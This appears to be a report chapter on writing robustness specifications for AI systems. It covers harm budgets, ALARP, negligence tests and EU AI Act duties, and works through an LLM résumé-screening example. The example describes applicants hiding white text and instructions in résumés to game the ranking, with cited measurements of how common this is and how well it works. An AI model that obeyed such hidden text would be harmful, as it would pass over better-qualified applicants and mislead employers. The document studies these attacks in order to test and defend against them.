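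For the mole classifier, an attacker might need a copy of the model, some skill in machine learning and access to the clinic's image files. That would justify a fairly low rating. If the model leaked and someone published a program that altered photographs automatically, the rating should rise, even though the share of vulnerable photographs would still be 2%.

A feasibility rating is easier to defend than a forecast of 2,000 attacks a year because engineers can check most of its inputs. But it is a ranking, not a probability, so it can't replace $N$ in a harm budget. It also leaves out the attacker's reward, and a difficult attack may be common if the reward is large enough.

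### As low as reasonably practicable

Another approach is to judge whether a developer has done enough to reduce the risk, without first choosing a target rate. Safety engineers call this the ALARP principle ("as low as reasonably practicable"). Some risks are too high to accept whatever the benefits, and some are low enough to need little further work. For risks in between, an organisation must keep adding precautions until the next one would cost grossly more than the risk reduction is worth. The acceptable error rate is the rate that remains at that point.

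The EU AI Act can be read as setting an ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") standard. Article 9 requires providers to reduce risks through design as far as "technically feasible", and someone must judge the remaining risk "acceptable". On this reading, a provider may stop when further measures would be grossly disproportionate to the risk they remove.

*Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) concludes that the Commission's original draft, which required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible", left no room for considering cost. The draft closely followed the wording of EU medical device law but omitted that law's definition of the phrase, which limits the duty to reductions that don't worsen the balance of benefit and risk.

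The Commission had already rejected an ALARP reading for medical devices in 2010, when it objected to a risk management standard that treated "as far as possible" as similar to ALARP. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) then clarified that manufacturers in Europe had to reduce all risks without considering economics. Bodies that certify medical devices complained that nobody knew when to stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised manufacturers to put their economic analysis in a separate document.

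Fraser and Bello y Villarino see a strict rule as a poor basis for trust, because companies will consider costs whatever the law says, and the rule encourages them to hide that they do. They preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which introduced a standard of reasonableness and let providers weigh risk measures against a system's benefits.

The final Act is a compromise. It uses Parliament's phrase "technically feasible" but not its phrase "reasonably judged to be acceptable". It also adopts the Council's wording limiting Article 9 to risks that a provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design or technical information. This gives the ALARP reading some support, but a company selling a mole classifier shouldn't rely on it to reject a safeguard on price alone, especially since its product may also fall under medical device law.

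### Negligence and reasonable security

Courts face a similar question when they decide whether someone was careless. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while nobody was on board to look after it. Judge Learned Hand proposed comparing the burden of a precaution, $B$, with the probability of the accident, $P$, multiplied by the size of the loss, $L$. Failing to take the precaution is negligent if

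$$B<P\,L$$

The mole clinics can use this test to decide whether to buy cameras that digitally sign every photograph. Suppose the signatures would prevent all tampering and cost €60,000 a year, and each unnecessary operation counts as €10,000 of harm. The table compares Hand's test with the two other rules, first for random tampering and then for attackers who choose vulnerable photographs.

| Rule | 4 operations a year (€40,000) | 200 operations a year (€2 million) |
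|---|---|---|
| Hand's test | Signatures not required | Required |
| ALARP | Probably required, since the cost is only 1.5 times the benefit | Required |
| "As far as possible", ignoring cost | Required | Required |

The choice of rule matters only in the first case. When a system faces capable attackers, the company should therefore put more work into estimating what those attackers can do than into arguing about how much weight the law gives to cost.

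US courts have applied similar reasoning to data security. Hackers broke into the hotel company Wyndham's computers three times in 2008 and 2009, and the Federal Trade Commission sued the company over its security. In 2015 a federal appeals court described the legal test as a cost-benefit analysis that includes the probability and size of the harm and the cost of stronger security. It added that, at least after the second attack, Wyndham should have known that its security might fail this test. A company's duty can therefore grow as it learns about attacks.

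In 2018, another appeals court threw out an FTC order that required the medical laboratory LabMD to have a "reasonable" security programme. The court found the order too vague to enforce because it didn't specify what the company had to do.

Both cases are relevant to a robustness specification, although neither was about AI. By Wyndham's logic, a developer who knows attackers have broken similar products would struggle to argue that an attack was unforeseeable. The LabMD ruling shows why a contract or regulatory order should state a threat model and a pass mark as well as asking for "reasonable" robustness.

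Hand's test requires putting a price on harm, and a company may be tempted to set it low when other people bear the loss. Fraser and Bello y Villarino argue that judgements about acceptable risk depend on values, so regulators and the people affected should have a say. For the mole classifier, patients should help decide how bad an unnecessary operation is, because it would leave them with scars.

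### When the error rate affects the number of attacks

The calculation of an acceptable error rate can include the choices of attackers who respond to weakness. Game theory, the study of decisions that depend on what other people will do, provides a simple model in which an attacker who wants money will try an attack if the expected reward is greater than the cost.

Suppose the dishonest surgeons earn €2,000 from each unnecessary operation, and each attempt costs them €2, including the risk of punishment. If they choose photographs at random, the dermatologist lets one false alarm in ten through, so the expected reward per attempt is 0.1 × €2,000 × $s$, or €200$s$, where $s$ is the success rate. Attacks stop being profitable when $s$ falls below 1%. At the harm budget's 2% limit, each attempt earns €4 on average and costs €2, so the surgeons have a reason to make many more than 2,000 attempts,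 and the budget would then fail.

Real attackers have different costs and skills, so the number of attempts would probably fall gradually instead of stopping at 1%. If attempts were proportional to the success rate, lowering the rate from 2% to 1% would also reduce them from 2,000 to 1,000, and unnecessary operations would fall from four to one.

Gilmer and colleagues describe a real case of this reasoning. Developers of machine-learning malware detectors often assume that a motivated attacker could fool the detectors. They deploy them where attackers have little financial reason to try, for example against known types of malware that unsophisticated criminals use.

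The model is less helpful when attackers can check photographs in advance. Every attempt then succeeds, and the expected reward is €200 whether 2% or 0.5% of photographs are vulnerable. To deter these attackers, the clinics would have to make each attempt harder or riskier, for example with signed photographs or a greater chance of prosecution. Deterrence also works poorly against people who attack for fun, revenge or ideology, whose rewards are hard to estimate.

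A second reply is to set the limit without predicting the attack frequency, by assuming that attackers tamper with every vulnerable photograph. With 200,000 photographs a year and a 2% failure rate, that means 4,000 false alarms and, after the dermatologist's check, 400 unnecessary operations. To keep unnecessary operations to four a year, the failure rate would have to be 4/(200,000 × 0.1), or 0.02%.

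This limit holds no matter how many attackers there are or how they choose their targets, as long as they stay within the permitted changes and the dermatologist's error rate stays the same. That error rate could change if attackers choose moles that also look suspicious to a doctor.

The worst-case limit is a hundred times stricter than 2%. By the $3/n$ rule, the company would need about 15,000 test photographs without a single failure to support a claim that the classifier meets it, three times as many as the mole specification requires. Even then, only certificates could rule out failures that the attack program missed. Possibly no classifier can meet the limit, because some tasks have a ceiling on robust accuracy. If so, the clinics could add another check before surgery. A second doctor who caught nine out of ten of the remaining false alarms, independently of the first, would lower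 $h$ to 0.01 and raise the limit to 0.2%.

Assuming the worst case makes sense when the harm is severe and attackers can choose their targets freely. It would be excessive for a spam filter, where most errors waste a few seconds of a user's time and the operator can block a new trick within hours.

The third reply is to start with a reasonable estimate and revise it after deployment. The EU's approval rules for self-driving vehicles require manufacturers to report safety-critical events without delay and to send a broader report every year. The yearly report covers cybersecurity events and must show that the vehicle's safety in use is consistent with the assessment made before it went on sale.

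A specification for the mole classifier could set the number of unnecessary operations that would trigger such a review. If the budget's assumptions are right and the events are independent, the clinics should see about four unnecessary operations a year from tampering, and the chance of ten or more is below 1%. Ten in a year would therefore be strong evidence that the attackers are more numerous or more skilful than the company assumed, and the clinics should stop relying on the classifier until someone finds the cause.

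Such a trigger works only if the clinics can recognise tampering. An undetected attack looks like an ordinary mistake, so the clinics should also compare a sample of stored photographs with the camera originals. Revising the limit after an attack also comes too late for the first victims. That may be tolerable for a few unnecessary operations on harmless moles, but a chatbot developer can't withdraw instructions for a dangerous weapon after someone has copied them. For such harms, the initial limit should assume a capable attacker.

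## A specification written out in full

Many employers use a language model to rank job applications, and a recruiter reads only the ones near the top. The EU AI Act treats such systems as high-risk. The attackers are applicants who alter their documents to rise in the ranking without being better qualified. This takes little technical skill. For example, an applicant can add white text to a white page, which a recruiter can't see but text-extraction software will pass to the model.

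### How many applicants do this

In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 real résumés from the recruitment platform hireEZ for hidden text meant to influence screening software. They found it in 2,030, or about 1%. More than 90% of the 2,030 contained no instructions to a model. Applicants mostly hid lists of skills, work experience or requirements copied from the job advert. In the data with the longest history, the share of résumés with hidden text was between 0.6% and 0.8% until 2023, about 1.2% in 2024 and 0.67% in late 2025.

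Zhang and colleagues call their 1% a lower bound because their detector may have missed some cases. But about 14% of the résumés it flagged in a validation exercise were false alarms, which lowers the estimate of the true share. They also read 100 résumés that two detectors had cleared and found no hidden text. By the $3/n$ rule, that only rules out a missed share above about 3%, which is three times the share they found.

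Other estimates vary widely. The Star (2025) reported that the staffing firm ManpowerGroup finds hidden text in roughly 10% of the résumés it scans with AI. The company told The Independent that the share among all the résumés it receives was probably a "single digit percentage", and the hiring platform Greenhouse estimated that 1% of its applications contain hidden text. Yet in a Greenhouse survey described by Fortune (2025), 41% of US job seekers admitted to using it. These figures can all be right, because someone who used hidden text once counts in the survey even if their other applications had none.

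The trick can work, at least in experiments. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) added self-promotional text with no new qualifications. It reliably improved an applicant's rank when candidates were similar and few of them used it. When candidates differed more, it helped less on average but sometimes put a weaker candidate above a stronger one. *ResumeShield* (2026), a review of research on the subject, reports that the benefit collapses when many applicants do it. Zhang and colleagues had no data on hiring decisions, so their study doesn't show how often hidden text leads to an interview.

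### The specification

Suppose a company sells a ranking system that employers use for 1,000 vacancies a year. Each vacancy attracts 100 applications, and the system puts ten of them on a shortlist for a recruiter to read. All the numbers in the table are invented for illustration.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Everything between the uploaded file and the shortlist: text extraction, a check for hidden text, a language model bought from another company, and the program that sorts the scores |
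| Reference ranking | Three recruiters compare applicants in pairs, using checked facts about their qualifications, without seeing the system's ranking |
| Definition of error | The altered application reaches the shortlist, the original did not, and at least one of the three recruiters does not prefer the attacker to the applicant who lost the place |
| Allowed changes | Hidden text of any kind, instructions to the model, self-praise and rewording |
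| Excluded changes | Visible lies, which the employer's checks of certificates and references should catch; breaking into the employer's computers |
| Knowledge | The job advert and the design of the defences, but not the model's weights or any scores. The attacker may practise on other language models |
| Attempts | Three versions of the application per vacancy |
| Counting | An attacker succeeds if any of the three versions causes an error |
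| Pass mark | At most 1% of attackers succeed, with 95% confidence |
| Sample | 1,000 attackers, each applying for a different vacancy; at most four may succeed |
| Ordinary error | The system agrees with the recruiters on at least 85% of 2,000 pairs of unaltered applications, and wrongly flags at most four of 10,000 honest documents |
| Evidence | Attacks that people and programs designed against this system, with all documents, settings and results |
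| Retest | Every year, and after a change of model or file type, a newly published attack that defeats the defences, or six or more harmful manipulations in a yearly check of 1,000 shortlisted applications |

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into five stages: parsing the documents, turning them into numbers, scoring, shortlisting and the final human decision. The specification covers the first four. A test of the language model alone could miss the hidden text, because the text enters during parsing.

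The attacker in the table knows more than the one Zhang and colleagues describe, who knows only that employers commonly use screening software. All the hidden instructions they found were in ordinary readable language, and none appeared to have been optimised by a program. Testing only against instructions like these would repeat the mistake of relying on old attacks, and applicants already share such tricks in online forums.

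### Where the numbers come from

The pass mark comes from a harm budget. Suppose an audit of recruiters' manual shortlists found that 20 of every 10,000 places went to padded applications instead of to people who were at least as well qualified. The company promises that its system will do no worse. The system fills 10,000 shortlist places a year, so the budget is 20 lost places a year.

The company assumes that 2% of the 100,000 applicants will manipulate their documents, twice the share that Zhang and colleagues found, and that none of these 2,000 would make the shortlist otherwise. Each error takes a place from someone, so at most 20 of the 2,000 manipulations may succeed, a rate of 1%. This limit depends heavily on the assumed share.

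| Applicants who manipulate | Attackers a year | Highest acceptable success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 2% |
| 2% | 2,000 | 1% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 41% | 41,000 | 0.05% |

The last row is probably too strict, because manipulation seems to lose much of its effect when it becomes common.

If the true success rate were 1%, a test with 1,000 attackers would produce ten successes on average, and the chance of four or fewer would be about 3%. The chance of five or fewer would be about 7%, which is too high for 95% confidence. The same calculation sets the limit on wrongly flagged documents, because a rate of 0.1% would also produce ten on average among 10,000. Each attacker applies for a different vacancy because attackers at the same vacancy would face the same competitors, so their results wouldn't be independent.

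A system needs a true success rate of about 0.2% to pass this test 95% of the time. At 0.5%, which is well within the limit, it would pass only 44% of the time.

The yearly check uses similar arithmetic. If manipulation takes 20 of 10,000 shortlist places, a random sample of 1,000 should contain about two of them. The chance of six or more is below 2%, so finding that many would be a good reason to retest.

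The limit on wrong flags matters because a defence can hurt more people than the attack does. In the validation exercise by Zhang and colleagues, the cheaper detector flagged 793 of 62,029 résumés, and they estimate that about 110 of these were honest. Typical causes were watermarks from file converters and decorative text in the background colour. At that rate, the system would flag about 178 honest applicants a year. If employers rejected them automatically, the defence would do almost nine times the total harm the budget allows.

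Their other detector compares an image of each page with the extracted text. It would wrongly flag about 71 applicants a year, but it finds fewer real cases. The researchers checked 100 résumés that both detectors had flagged, and all of them had been manipulated. A company that acted only when both detectors flagged a résumé would probably meet the limit, but it would miss about 29% of the real cases that at least one detector found.

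It would be safer to delete the hidden text, rank what remains and let a person decide what to do about the applicant. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) includes a handover to a human among the checks it derives from Article 15. But people also make false accusations. *'No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people'* (Cawley, 2026) reports a study in which 90% of recruiters admitted rejecting real candidates they had taken for AI.

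### Who decides the correct ranking?

Changing an applicant's file doesn't change their qualifications, just as altering a photograph of a mole doesn't change the mole. The corrupted-instance definition of error therefore fits, but there is no test comparable to a biopsy that can establish which candidate is better.

Past hiring decisions would be easy to obtain as a reference, but they include mistakes and prejudices, and they don't show how rejected applicants would have performed. A panel of recruiters can apply the written job requirements more consistently, but its members may share the same prejudices. Punzi and colleagues suggest asking how the provider chose its labellers, whether they work for the organisation, and whether the process included a variety of perspectives.

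The panel also limits how much accuracy the company can promise. The 85% requirement assumes that a single recruiter agrees with the panel's majority about 85% of the time. If experienced recruiters can't do better, requiring 95% would mostly reward a system for copying the three panelists' habits.

Baxi and colleagues found that manipulation works best among similar candidates, so near-ties are a particular problem. Suppose the attacker and the displaced applicant are equally qualified, and each of the three recruiters picks one at random. A majority would prefer the attacker half the time, and under a majority rule those displacements would not count as failures. All three would prefer the attacker only one time in eight, so the specification requires unanimity.

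Requiring all three recruiters to agree produces some false failures. If the attacker really is better qualified and each recruiter independently has a 90% chance of noticing, all three will agree only 73% of the time. In the other 27%, the test counts an error even though the altered document corrected the ranking. The company accepts these false failures to miss fewer real ones.

Comparing pairs also saves work, because the recruiters only have to judge the attacks that reached a shortlist instead of ranking all 100,000 applications in the attack test.

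### When does rewriting become manipulation?

Cawley (2026) reports in *Job applicants know AI is reading their CV* that applicants also rewrite their CVs because they know AI will read them. Much of this rewriting is harmless. Zhang and colleagues draw the line at hidden text, but hidden text might list skills that the applicant really has. Baxi and colleagues study self-promotion that adds no qualifications, but that description would also fit "highly motivated team player".

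The specification doesn't require anyone to judge the applicant's honesty. Suppose someone changes "led a team of six" to "managed six direct reports" because the advert uses that phrase, and moves from 40th place to eighth. The qualifications are the same, so under the test the change in rank is the system's error. The applicant has done nothing wrong, and the result gives the employer no reason to penalise them.

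The employer needs a separate rule for applicants' conduct. For example, the employer could reject an applicant only if the hidden text contains a false claim or an instruction to the software, and state this rule in the advert.

Sometimes a rewrite mentions a real qualification that the original left out. The recruiters would already have this information from the checked facts, but the system would not, so it would be reasonable for the ranking to change. Testers should therefore start from originals that mention every relevant fact.

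### Is an applicant an "unauthorised third party"?

The doubt about whether Article 15(5) covers customers who jailbreak a chatbot also applies to applicants, since the employer asked for the document. The more convincing reading, as with the chatbot, is that an invitation to apply doesn't include permission to tamper with the scoring. Article 15(5) also mentions "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which describes hidden text well.

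If that reading fails, the provider may still have to address hidden text. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) cites the Article 9 duty to assess risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act defines as use that departs from the system's intended purpose but may result from foreseeable human behaviour. The definition fits imperfectly because the employer uses the system and the applicant only sends it a file. But the published evidence makes hidden text easy to foresee, and a provider that ignored it would take a considerable risk. Owotogbe and colleagues note that fines for breaching provider obligations can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

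Honest rewording is harder to call an attack. If it changes the ranking, the failure fits better under the Act's requirements for accuracy and for resilience to errors and inconsistencies. A single test can provide evidence for several legal duties, so the company should record which kind of change caused each failure.

### Two imagined test reports

Suppose an employer is choosing between two products, Alder and Birch. Alder's brochure says the product agrees with expert recruiters 93% of the time and blocks 99.2% of manipulated documents.

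| Test | Required | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with recruiters on unaltered pairs | At least 85% | 93% | 88% |
| Manipulated documents blocked, out of 3,000 | No requirement | 99.2% | 99.9% |
| Successful attackers, out of 1,000 | At most 4 | 21 | 3 |
| Honest documents wrongly flagged, out of 10,000 | At most 4 | 2 | 4 |
| **Result** | | **Fails** | **Passes** |

The specification counts attackers, not documents. Each of the 1,000 attackers sent Alder three documents, and 21 attackers got at least one through, so Alder's rate is 2.1%, above the 1% limit. Counting documents instead would give 24 of 3,000, or 0.8%, which is below the limit. With 2,000 attackers a year, Alder's rate means about 42 applicants would lose their places, more than twice the budget. Three of 1,000 attackers succeeded against Birch, which gives an upper bound of about 0.78% with 95% confidence,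 or at most about 16 lost places a year.

An employer might reasonably object that Alder is still the better product, because its five-point advantage in agreement with recruiters could affect far more applicants than the difference in lost places. The specification sets a separate limit for each kind of error instead of weighing one against the other. This is sensible because news of a successful trick can spread, and if 10% of applicants manipulated their documents, Alder's 42 lost places would become 210. An employer who still prefers Alder should change the harm budget openly and explain why, before looking at any more test results.

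Alder may also be easy to repair. If 18 of its 21 failures came from hidden copies of the job advert, the company could remove hidden text from the model's input. The company would then have to repeat the whole test with new vacancies and new attacks, since a repair designed around the old failures would probably do well on them.

### Checking the specification against audit requirements

The 43 audit requirements that Owotogbe and colleagues collected offer a way to look for gaps. They started with 2,890 records, kept 74 studies and sorted the requirements into 16 categories. Their 128 respondents gave 5,504 ratings, of which 81.20% were "agree" or "strongly agree". Forty-one of the requirements had support from at least 75% of respondents, and the other two had 73.44% and 71.88%. After comments from two respondents, they added a 44th requirement on components from outside suppliers, but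 nobody has rated it.

This evidence has weaknesses beyond the respondents' limited audit experience. Only 143 of 1,720 invited people responded, 57% of the final sample were aged 18 to 24, and nobody has yet tested the requirements in a real audit. The literature search also required words such as "practitioner" and "interview", so it may have missed technical work on attacks. The list is still useful as a reminder of what a specification's author might forget.

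| Requirement | Respondents in favour | Does the specification meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| State the system boundary, failures, assumptions and justified exclusions | 81.25% | Mostly; it gives no reason for excluding break-ins |
| Identify trade-offs with other properties | 81.25% | Partly; it covers accuracy and wrong flags, but not cost or fairness |
| Reassess after relevant changes | 83.59% | Yes |
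| Compare results for different groups | 83.59% | No |
| Say who handles problems and approves continued use | 83.59% | No |
| Include an independent reviewer | 75.78% | No |
| Involve affected people | 76.56% | No; applicants have no say |
| Report limitations and residual risks | 86.72% | Partly; the harm budget states one risk |
| Assess outside suppliers' components | Not rated | Partly; a new model triggers a retest |

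Some of these gaps are easy to close. The company can name a person with the authority to suspend the system, hire a reviewer who had no part in building it, and ask applicants' representatives whether 20 lost places a year is acceptable.

Comparing groups takes more data. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 honest documents come from people who wrote their applications in a second language. All four permitted wrong flags could fall on these documents, a rate of 0.4%, and the system would still pass. To show with the same confidence that the rate for this group is below 0.1%, the company would need 10,000 documents from that group alone. Zhang and colleagues found slightly more flagged résumés from Asia and Europe than from North America. They didn't report false alarms by region, so honest applicants in some regions may face more false alarms than others.

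The hardest gap to close concerns the language model, which comes from another company. Punzi and colleagues point out that the AI Act entitles a buyer to only high-level information about such a model, while the detailed documentation goes to regulators. The supplier might update the model without the buyer knowing that a retest is due, so the contract should fix the model's version or require notice of every change.

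A full retest after every small update would be expensive, and at least one of Owotogbe and colleagues' respondents warned against reassessment after every minor change. The company could instead repeat the attacks of 100 stored attackers after each update and run the full test if two or more succeed. This check would trigger the full test 96% of the time if the true success rate had risen to 5%, and would cause a false alarm less than 2% of the time if the rate were still 0.2%. Stored attacks can only show that old weaknesses have returned or grown, so the yearly test would still need new attacks.
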